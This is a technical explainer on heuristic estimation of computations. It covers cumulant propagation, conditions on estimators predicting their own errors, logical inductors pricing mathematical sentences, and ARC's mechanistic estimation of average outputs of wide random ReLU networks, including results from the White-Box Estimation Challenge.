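The gate-by-gate method improves if the estimator tracks more than the average at each gate. Christiano and colleagues developed this idea for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The factors have means 0 and 1, so presuming they are independent gives an estimate of 0 for the mean output. But both factors contain z₂, and their covariance is 1. Adding the covariance to the estimate gives the exact mean, 1.

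Relations among three or more values require cumulants. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables it is

$$\kappa(X,Y,Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)(Z-\mu_Z)\big]$$

where each μ is the mean of the variable beside it. This measures whatever the three do together that their means and covariances do not account for. If it is zero, the average of XYZ is the product of the three means, plus each covariance times the mean of the remaining variable. In cumulant propagation, an argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the estimator sets all the others to zero. Merging arguments is then easy, since the estimator just joins the lists. ARC has since applied the same idea to neural networks.

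Cumulant propagation has every property in the table except respect for proofs. It can output negative values for squares, and for Boolean circuits it can output probabilities below 0 or above 1. Two inputs are enough to see how. Let the first gate output 1 only on (0, 0), the second only on (0, 1) and the third only on (1, 0). Each outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and since no two do so together, each pair has covariance −1/16. If the estimator tracks these covariances but not the cumulant of all three gates, its probability that all three output 1 is

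$$\left(\frac14\right)^3 - 3 \times \frac14 \times \frac1{16} = -\frac{1}{32}$$

Replacing the negative number with 0 is a poor remedy because it violates linearity and discards the information that went into the estimate. The estimator correctly gives a probability of 0 that the first two gates both output 1. Its estimates are −1/32 for the case where the third gate also outputs 1 and +1/32 for the case where it doesn't. If we change only the −1/32 to 0, the two estimates no longer add up to 0.

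Maximum entropy fills in some missing values better than setting them to zero does. One example is the missing covariances in a chain of related variables, where a program can also compute the resulting variances quickly. But suppose we know that a variable X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of 0 and a fourth cumulant of 100, but we don't know its sixth. Setting the sixth to zero gives an estimate of roughly −9,000 for the average of (100X − X³)², which can't be negative. Maximum entropy gives no estimate here, because no distribution with the known values has the greatest entropy. One can always get closer to the entropy of a bell curve by letting X take larger values with smaller probability.

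Neyman's thesis contains an estimator for Boolean circuits with the opposite strengths. It uses linear programming to find estimates that satisfy all the constraints imposed by linearity and respect for proofs. Its estimates therefore never contradict a proof it has received. But they change when it receives an argument that contains no useful information, so it lacks independence of irrelevant arguments.

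### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* seeks a property that would rule out such behavior. People who update their beliefs by the rules of probability can't predict whether new information will raise or lower an estimate, because if they could, they would already have changed it. The paper proposes that a heuristic estimator should likewise be unable to predict its own errors.

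Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The default estimate is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. An argument π₁₀₁ proves that the first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Another, π₁₀₂, proves that the second digit is 4, which lowers the estimate back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate is 78, the true value.

The simplest formal version of the principle is called iterated estimation. For any set of arguments Π and any part Π′ of it,

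$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi')$$

When the estimator has only π₁₀₁, its estimate of what it would output if it also had π₁₀₂ should be its current estimate, 90.5. That output would actually be 90, but this can't be determined from π₁₀₁.

A related condition, error orthogonality, says that estimates of other quantities should not help to predict the error either. For any X, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

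$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0$$

If this were not 0, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding some multiple of the estimate of X. Without the restriction to parts of Π, the expression can be nonzero. For example, suppose that X is the sixth digit of √101, that Π and Π₁ are empty, and that Π₂ contains π₁₀₁. The expression is then (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. Anyone with more information can predict the errors of someone with less, so this result is not a fault in the estimator.

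Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing expressions of this form and returning the required answer, without giving more sensible estimates for other expressions. The conditions also do little to constrain estimates for simple inputs, because every equation they imply contains the code of an estimator that nobody has written yet.

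The paper therefore tried a version without self-reference, called accuracy. It draws the quantity Y at random from a distribution D and requires the errors of an estimator f to be unrelated to a given predictor X:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0$$

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, and its error, 2c₁, is independent of its value. But the error is correlated with c₁, since the average of 2c₁ × c₁ is 2. The estimator is therefore not accurate with respect to c₁, and adding 2c₁ to it corrects this.

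The paper tests linear regression as a way for an estimator to merge arguments on two problems, and rejects it. Regression finds the weighted sum of several predictors that has the smallest average squared error. It at first seemed to solve the problem of merging because this sum is automatically accurate with respect to each predictor.

One was to estimate the average product of n related variables that each follow a bell curve with mean 0. The exact answer takes every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results. Four variables have only three pairings, but twenty have 654,729,075. An argument can add up some of the pairings, and clever grouping sometimes makes it possible to add up a huge number of them at once. Now suppose that two arguments each cover s pairings and have k of them in common. If the covariances are themselves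 independent draws from a bell curve, regression gives each argument the weight

$$\frac{s}{s+k}$$

This weight is 1 when the arguments have no pairings in common and 1/2 when they are identical. Merging them with these weights requires knowing k, the number of pairings they share, which can be as hard to compute as the number of solutions to a satisfiability formula. The proof builds one argument whose pairings represent all ways of setting the variables and another whose pairings represent all ways of satisfying each clause, so the pairings they share represent the formula's solutions. This rules out only an efficient method for finding exact regression weights. The paper conjectures that no other efficient method produces an accurate merge. One can estimate the weights by drawing random pairings, but the number of draws needed can grow exponentially when two arguments overlap almost completely.

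The other problem was the permanent. If the entries are independent draws from a bell curve, regression adds the row and column estimates, scales the result, and subtracts a multiple of the naive estimate. For a three-row table with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the naive one is positive, so the merged estimate is negative even though no entry is. The multiplicative rule that gave 12 for the small table never does this when the entries are positive, but the paper identifies no natural distribution over which that rule is accurate. Requiring accuracy therefore favors regression, despite its nonsensical estimates, and excludes the more sensible multiplicative rule.

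Perhaps the greatest objection, according to the paper, is that accuracy depends on the distribution D, and the choice of D seems arbitrary. An estimate for one circuit should follow from what we know about that circuit, and it is unclear which population of other circuits should affect the estimate.

In its October 2024 summary, ARC wrote that linearity and respect for proofs had held up over time but were not enough to determine a reasonable estimator. It still had no satisfactory way to formalize unpredictable errors. By then it had mostly turned to modeling the joint distribution of the values inside a circuit or network and deriving every estimate from that model. If the model is a genuine probability distribution, its estimates are linear and its probabilities cannot be negative. The difficulty is finding a model that can represent any structure a network might have without requiring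 too much computation.

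## Betting on unproved statements with logical induction

A heuristic estimator bases its estimates on the arguments people give it. Other researchers have tried to assign probabilities to mathematical statements using only computing time and a growing list of theorems.

### The probability of a distant digit

Well-known methods would eventually determine whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7, but no computer could get that far. Someone betting on it should give a 7 a probability of about 10%. Philosophers call this logical uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about a hidden coin, it can shrink through calculation alone.

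Standard probability theory does not allow an answer of 10%. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so we must be equally sure of both. If the digit is not a 7, the probability must be 0. The usual defense of such rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose money. Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this is too demanding. To set up such bets against someone who says 10%, a bookmaker only needs to know the digit.

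I. J. Good described the problem in 1950. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule about implication only once someone has proved that A implies B, and Paul Christiano explored a similar idea in 2014. But this approach doesn't say what the probability should be before the proof. In 1964 Haim Gaifman asked what the beliefs of a reasoner with unlimited time should look like. He wanted them to be coherent, meaning that they obey all the rules of probability and assign probability 1 to every theorem. He also wanted the reasoner to become certain of a general claim after seeing every instance of it confirmed. Marcus Hutter and colleagues later defined attractive probabilities for sentences, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that no program can approximate them. No program can meet both of Gaifman's conditions in the limit, either.

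In 2012, Demski had already found a program whose probabilities become coherent in the limit. A program can easily get theorems right eventually by giving each one probability 0 until it finds a proof and 1 from then on. Assigning sensible probabilities before it finds a proof is much harder.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each sentence as a contract that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The contract's price is the sentence's probability, so the contract on the digit of pi should cost about 10 cents.

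A slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n symbols. Each day the market sets a price for every sentence. Traders are programs that read all the prices so far and decide how many shares to buy or sell. A trader's running time on day n must be bounded by some polynomial in n.

Many contracts will never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. To value a trader's holdings, we therefore consider every way of labeling sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let T_i be the trader's purchases, sales and payments on day i, let D_n be the theorems published by day n, and let 𝒫𝒞(D_n) be the set of permitted labelings W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

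$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \in \mathcal{PC}(D_n) \Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper one. In other words, the trader risks only a fixed sum and its possible gains are unlimited. A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each new share. A trader can also profit from sentences that no one ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 under every permitted labeling, even if the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ.

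### Setting the prices

The prices have to allow for what the traders will do, but the traders look at the prices before they act. Take a single sentence and a single trader, and let T(p) be the number of shares it buys at price p, with a negative number for sales. The market needs a price that satisfies

$$p = \max\big(0, \min(1,\; p + T(p))\big)$$

The trader can't profit at a price p that satisfies this equation. If T(p) is 0, the trader doesn't buy or sell anything. If T(p) is positive, the equation can hold only at p = 1, and a share that costs $1 can never make a profit. If T(p) is negative, it can hold only at p = 0, so the trader is selling shares for $0. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that prices satisfying the equation exist, even for many sentences at once, as long as the number of shares traded changes continuously with the prices.

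Without continuity there might be no solution. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would win at any price. A continuous trader can't jump from buying to selling, so there must be some price at which it doesn't trade. When a new sentence of this kind comes up every day, the prices converge to 50 cents.

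One market also has to withstand every efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues list all of them and combine the first n into a single large trader on day n. Trader number k takes part with every possible budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars, at a scale of 2^(−k−b), and may never risk more than its budget. The most that the combined trader can lose is therefore

$$\sum_{k \ge 1}\sum_{b \ge 1} b \cdot 2^{-k-b} = 2 \text{ dollars}$$

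If any member could make unlimited profits, so could the combined trader, since the other members' losses cannot exceed $2. But the market sets prices so that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1. So no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The resulting prices are a compromise between the traders. If one trader buys 0.1 − p shares and another buys (0.3 − p)/2, their orders cancel out at a price of about 17 cents. If the digits then favor the trader that aimed for 10 cents, the other uses up its budget and gradually loses influence on the price.

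### Guarantees without deadlines

Each guarantee follows from the criterion because some trader could profit if the guarantee failed. For example, if a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. So every price converges, and the same kind of argument shows that the limiting prices are coherent.

Let sentence n be "the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7". The nth digit would be too easy, because a trader has time to calculate it by day n. If no efficient trader can pick out days on which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of sentence n on day n converges to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader that kept selling would make about 5 cents a share on average.

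Prices can also reflect a pattern long before anyone proves each case. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. We can prove the case for input n by running the program, but the run may take far longer than n days. The price on day n of "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" still approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced correct formulas without proofs. After enough of the formulas had turned out to be correct, Hardy could believe the next one before proving it.

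Logical inductors are calibrated in a limited sense. If infinitely many sentences are priced near 80 cents, and the share of them that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But the share may not converge. Suppose the parity of one distant digit of pi determines whether the first sentence is true, the parity of another determines whether the next 10 are true, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for each sentence, but each group is about nine times as large as all the earlier groups combined, so the share of true sentences can swing from 90% to 10% and back.

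ARC would like an estimator that cannot predict its own errors, and logical inductors have a version of this property. Let φₙ be the sentence for day n, and let f(n) be a later day, chosen by a suitable rule. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big] \to 0$$

where ℙₙ is the price on day n and 𝔼ₙ is the market's own forecast on that day. An inductor that expects a price to rise will, in the long run, already have raised it.

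But none of these results limits how long the market can take to reach good prices. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the criterion ignores any finite number of days. The result about pi therefore does not guarantee a good price for a statement about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit in particular.

No general deadline is possible. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so it would eventually miss one of these deadlines. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for axioms strong enough to describe computation.

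The algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation because it searches through lists of prices by brute force. If the day's trades involve 100 sentences, it has to test each list against as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical.

Logical induction also doesn't determine which questions deserve more computing time, or what to do with the answers. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies agents that repeatedly face choices, including bets on remote digits of pi. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes using a logical inductor to estimate whether another program will cooperate while the search for a proof continues. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines the older question of what computable inductive logics cannot do.

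### Twin primes with and without the argument

The twin prime argument shows that an inductor and an estimator arrive at a number differently. Suppose the question on day n is whether a twin prime pair begins among the ln²x numbers after x, where x = 10^(10ⁿ). The basic argument gives one pair on average. If the pairs are scattered at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Accounting for small divisors with the twin prime constant raises the average to 1.32 and the chance to 73%. A good heuristic estimator would output 63% as soon as it received the basic argument and 73% as soon as it received the correction.

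A logical inductor receives no arguments. If the twin primes look random to every efficient trader, the inductor's price will converge to 73 cents, but only because traders that bet on other values lose money. It takes about 80 settled cases to distinguish 73% from 63% with reasonable confidence, and by then x has 10⁸⁰ digits. Some traders may calculate with the twin prime constant, and they could correct the price much sooner if they have already done well on smaller primes, though no theorem establishes how soon.

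The twin prime conjecture itself is harder to bet on, because no finite list of pairs can prove or refute it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if the contract paid out only when someone found a proof, its price would measure provability instead of truth. A logical inductor avoids this by valuing contracts under every permitted labeling. The price converges to $1 if the axioms prove the conjecture and to $0 if they refute it. If they do neither, the price settles somewhere in between, even if there are infinitely many twin primes.

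According to Christiano and colleagues, a logical inductor would not change its probability for the conjecture when it found the heuristic argument, but it would eventually come to rely on such arguments if they kept predicting well. Traders that had profited from those predictions could then buy shares in the conjecture and raise the price. The heuristic estimator would immediately give the conjecture a probability of 1.

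Garrabrant and colleagues write that Yitang Zhang's bound on gaps between primes tempted them to raise their probability for the conjecture, and they ask how much it should rise. Neither method gives a satisfying answer, because the inductor's guarantees do not determine the size of the change and an estimator that already assigns the conjecture a probability of 1 cannot raise it.

The estimator is also not guaranteed to be calibrated, and Christiano and colleagues say it need not be. Nobody has defined an estimator that behaves as described here, whereas a logical inductor is a definite program with proven properties.

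### Should every unrefuted statement have a chance?

A logical inductor's price for a sentence can converge to 0 only if the axioms refute the sentence. Otherwise, a trader with $1 could buy a share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than its dollar, but it would end up with an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth $1. This property is called non-dogmatism, and most methods for assigning probabilities to sentences have it. For logical inductors, the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence φ is at least

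$$C \cdot 2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$$

where κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints φ, and C is a fixed positive number.

Heuristic arguments have no such minimum. One example is the claim that no digit of pi after the 10¹⁰⁰th is a 7. If the digits are independent, the probability that none of the next N is a 7 is 0.9ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the heuristic estimate for the whole claim is 0. A logical inductor's probability for the claim may drop to 0 only if the axioms refute it, which they do if any of those digits is a 7.

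This matters for ARC's soundness condition, which requires every true statement to stay heuristically plausible. The basic form requires only a probability above 0. Christiano and colleagues also give a stricter form, which sets the minimum at ε · 2^(−|φ|), where |φ| is the statement's length in bits and ε is a small positive number. A logical inductor's limiting prices satisfy a condition of the same form if the axioms prove nothing false. But meeting this condition doesn't explain why any statement is true, since the inductor gives the same kind of minimum to false statements that the axioms fail to refute.

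Christiano and colleagues grant that non-dogmatism seems reasonable, but they question whether it is fundamental and whether every statement deserves some chance of being true "just because". They would rather find an estimator that can lower a statement's probability to 0 without a disproof, yet never permanently rules out a true statement. Every true general statement would then have a reason that the estimator could recognize. An estimator could also keep the probability above 0 to allow for an argument that no one has found yet. They ask whether that caution would be justified, or whether the probability might stay above 0 forever to allow for an argument that doesn't exist.

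### Giving arguments to an inductor

One might try to turn a logical inductor into an estimator by conditioning it on an argument. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ as the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at $1. They prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ.

This works for adding an axiom, but a heuristic argument mixes proven steps with steps that presume independence. The proven steps are theorems, which the deductive process would publish anyway, so conditioning on them only makes them available sooner. Presuming independence is a rule for making an estimate, not a sentence that could be true or false. The conclusion's price would respond properly only if the traders had already learned how such steps bear on it. Early conditional prices can also be absurd. If "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ alone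 costs 1 cent, the ratio is 1,200%, and the mistake is hidden only because conditional prices are capped at 100%.

We could instead show the inductor many arguments and tell it later whether each conclusion was right. It might then learn which kinds of argument are reliable, and its prices could become very good estimates. But those estimates would be based on how often similar arguments had been right before, much as sampling is based on earlier runs, and would give no reason for the answer.

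Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to need both deduction and learning from observations. They concentrate on deduction partly because it has received less attention, and partly because it might have a simple formal theory, though they doubt that reasoning under uncertainty as a whole does. They also hope to use deduction to explain why a machine learning system behaves as it does. Similarly, they think a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might become a good heuristic estimator, but they want to understand what it would have learned.

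## Estimating the average output of a random neural network

A logical inductor improves its prices by observing which bets pay off. ARC wants estimates deduced from a computation itself, and it has come closest to that goal with neural networks whose weights are still random because training has not begun. The networks are multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common design:

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big)$$

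The network has width n and L hidden layers. Each W is an n × n table of weights drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The input x is a list of n independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Given the weights, the task is to estimate the network's average output over all such inputs without running it on any of them.

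The estimate has to be accurate for one particular network. The expected output over all possible choices of weights is exactly 0, because each weight in the last layer is as likely to be negative as positive. But a given network's average output usually differs from 0 by an amount that depends on its weights.

### Two ReLU units

ARC's method is cumulant propagation, which it first proposed for circuits that add and multiply. The estimator starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. If a layer's values have means μ and covariances Σ, multiplying them by a weight matrix W gives means Wμ and covariances WΣWᵀ exactly, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule.

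The ReLU step needs a default assumption about its inputs, and the simplest version of the estimator treats them as jointly normal, with the means and covariances it has tracked. An input with mean 0 and variance σ² then gives an output with a mean of σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, and a variance of about 0.34σ².

Here is a network small enough to solve exactly. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes

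$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2), \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2)$$

The two inputs to the first pair of ReLUs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. So the outputs a₁ and a₂ each have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, and their covariance is 0.18. Their difference u = a₁ − a₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.32. If u were normally distributed, the average of y would be √0.32 × 0.40, or about 0.23.

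| What the estimator tracks | Estimated average of y | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 0 | −100% |
| Means and variances | 0.33 | +85% |
| Means, variances and covariance | 0.23 | +27% |
| The same, plus the fourth cumulant of u | 0.21 | +16% |
| Exact answer | 0.18 | |

The first row applies ReLU to the mean of u, which is 0. The second presumes that a₁ and a₂ are independent. The third still overestimates because u does not follow a bell curve. Both units output zero about a third of the time, so u is often exactly 0. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure this kind of departure. The third cumulant of u is zero by symmetry, and the fourth, κ₄, is about 0.22. It changes the estimate by

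$$-\frac{\kappa_4}{24\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma^3} \approx -0.02$$

### Why width helps

Two units are a hard case for this method. Suppose u instead combined a hundred independent copies of the pair, each scaled by 1/10. Its variance would stay the same, but its fourth cumulant would be 100 × (1/10)⁴ = 1/100 of what it was. Ignoring it would cause an error of about 0.0002, or a tenth of a percent. In a wide random network, every value is a sum of many small contributions, so the bell curve is already a good approximation and higher cumulants add smaller and smaller corrections.

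In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, ARC finds that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. Increasing K also requires more computation, since a layer of n = 256 values has about 65,000 covariances, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4 billion fourth-order ones. ARC stores cumulants of order three and above in a factored form, which reduces computing time by roughly a factor of n without changing the answer.

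Formulas for passing means and variances through ReLU go back at least to Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton in 1999, and others later added covariances. ARC extended the method to any order and analyzed the error, which exposed a flaw in the obvious version. For two values with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance ρ, the covariance after ReLU is

$$\frac{\rho}{4} + \frac{\rho^2}{4\pi} + \cdots$$

Two different neurons in a layer of 256 typically have a ρ of around 1/16, so the first term alone is about 2% too low. But a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1 and the first term is 27% too low, however wide the network is. ARC therefore calculates variances separately. When it removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

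### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC compares its estimates with sampling because of a conjecture it made in 2025, the matching sampling principle. In the average-case version, a computation M(c, x) has two random inputs, and the estimator sees only c, which here is the network's weights. The conjecture is that for every such M there is a mechanistic estimator G that meets two conditions at any tolerance ε:

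$$\text{running time of } G(c, \varepsilon) = O\!\left(\frac{\text{running time of } M}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M(c,x)]\big]$$

Running M on 1/ε² random inputs takes about that long and gives exactly that expected squared error. The estimator therefore has to do at least as well as sampling in the same time, up to a constant factor. This is required only on average over c, so the estimator may be badly wrong about a few networks. A harder version of the problem covers trained networks and gives the estimator advice about what training produced.

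The Alignment Research Center asks only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, because some computations have no structure to exploit. For example, the earlier circuit's output depends on only ten of its inputs, which have 1,024 possible combinations. If there is time to run only 512 of them and the outputs follow no pattern, a mechanistic estimator would run those 512 and count each of the rest as 1/2. Its expected squared error would be a quarter of sampling's, which is better but not dramatically so.

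The intuition behind the conjecture is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. ARC calls the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play.

ARC has proved a version of the conjecture for wide random networks with a fixed number of hidden layers and polynomial activation functions. As the width n grows, the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n²/ε²), the same as sampling. The factored version takes O(n/ε²), which is n times faster, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both results require that ε shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks in ARC's experiments, but ARC believes it can be extended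 to them.

### Where the method wins and loses

ARC tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256, using five random sets of weights. To find the true averages, it ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. It then compared the methods by the number of arithmetic operations they used.

| Hidden layers, at width 256 | Best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
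| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Better at low orders, worse once K reaches 4 |

A standard improvement to sampling, choosing inputs that are spread more evenly than random ones, helped by at most a factor of 10. Two other common activation functions gave results similar to ReLU's.

The advantage over sampling was greater for rare events. ARC replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a value exceeds 3 and estimated how often it does. Given enough computing time for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The third-order method's typical error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer.

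The method's main weakness is that it becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. ARC conjectures that its mean squared error scales as (L/n)ᴷ for a network with L layers of width n, where K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. This roughly fits ARC's measurements. Going from 4 layers to 32 would then make the error 512 times larger at K = 3, while the error of sampling does not grow with depth. The method also does poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make it worse. It often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimized the code for real hardware.

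### Products of random factors

The same strategy works for some problems that do not involve neural networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers quantities of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[F(c_1, x)\,F(c_2, x)\cdots F(c_k, x)\big]$$

where c₁, …, c_k are random and known. For example, let each cᵢ be a random direction, and let F be 1 if x lies on the same side of the origin as cᵢ and 0 otherwise. The average is then the chance that a random point x is on the right side of all k dividing planes. The presumption of independence gives 1/2ᵏ. With two directions whose correlation is 0.6, the true chance is 35%, not 25%.

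The estimator multiplies in one factor at a time. After each step it replaces the product so far with a simpler function, because the description would otherwise grow exponentially. The known distribution of the remaining factors indicates which features of the function are likely to affect the final average, so the estimator can choose well what to discard. Cumulant propagation has the same form, with layers in place of factors.

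The method matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for the dividing planes and for the number of solutions to a given random 3-SAT formula. It remains further behind sampling for the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. If the entries are +1 or −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial because the products that make up the permanent are uncorrelated. An estimator can then compute as many products as time allows and estimate the rest as 0.

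### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as depth grows, and invited the public to improve them. AIcrowd, a platform for machine learning contests, has run the challenge since May 2026. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate their average outputs within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed operations used, which is counted as at least one half. Lower scores are better. Any method is allowed, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

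The contest results have not supported this so far. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set a width of 256, a depth of 32 layers, and a compute budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network, with $50,000 in prizes. The best-performing methods were mostly variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

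A contestant, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the contestants' own write-ups with help from a language model. These scores are from the survey and the public leaderboard it describes, not from the final evaluation on unseen networks:

| Phase 1 entry | Score, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| A mechanistic entry from Team Puffi | 16.5 |
| Plain sampling, for comparison | 6.5 |
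| Evenly spread inputs | 0.97 |
| Evenly spread inputs with a partly mechanistic correction | 0.91 |
| Top of the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.18 |

Two entries had ranked even higher, with accuracy that no published technique could explain, but they disappeared when AIcrowd recomputed the leaderboard.

Team Puffi's mechanistic entry lost to plain sampling but improved greatly on ARC's method. It kept the third-order cumulants and replaced the fourth-order ones with a compressed summary. Its squared error at the last layer was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, which used about 200 times as much compute. However, the team fitted some of the constants to other random networks, so the estimate is not purely deductive.

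The fourth entry in the table, from the same team, combined mechanistic estimation with sampling. The team estimated the values at the ninth layer mechanistically, compared them with the sampled values there, and used the difference to correct the sampled average of the output. This reduced the squared error by about 18%. In practice, the best use of a mechanistic estimate in a deep network may be to improve an estimate made by sampling.

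Sampling's success in Phase 1 is consistent with ARC's theorem, which applies when depth is fixed and width grows. jamesrahenry compared a simple mechanistic method with plain sampling on a much smaller budget, equal to about 2n runs. The two methods performed about equally well at Phase 1's width and depth. The depth at which sampling matched the mechanistic method rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024.

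For Phase 2, AIcrowd changed the networks to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This made the ratio of depth to width 1/64, the same as in ARC's own successful tests with 4 layers. The phase had $100,000 in prizes and closed on October 17. ARC judges a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

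### Random networks as a baseline

ARC's theorem averages a network's output over inputs while holding the weights fixed. Most of the theory of wide networks, which borrows its methods from statistical physics, usually holds the input fixed and studies how the output varies over random weights. In the limit of infinite width the outputs follow a joint bell curve, a result that goes back to Radford Neal in the 1990s, and corrections for finite width also use cumulants. Physicists would call an average over weights annealed and ARC's average quenched. An annealed average describes what networks of a given design are typically like, much as the mean-field estimate describes a typical magnet. Annealed theory can predict how far from 0 a network's average output is likely to be, but finding the average for a particular network requires its weights.

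A random network needs no explanation beyond the default assumptions, because no process has arranged its weights to do anything. The estimator therefore receives only the weights and no argument π. If the estimate for a trained network is off by far more than it would be for random networks of the same width and depth, the Alignment Research Center infers that there is a structural reason for the difference.

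The two-unit network shows how this could happen. Suppose the hundred pairs are all copies of the same pair, with the same inputs. Tracking covariances still gives the correct variance for u, but the departures from a bell curve now add up instead of averaging out, and the estimate is 27% too high instead of 0.1%. An error that large would be very unlikely if the weights were random, so it would show that the units were working together, but not what they were doing or why.

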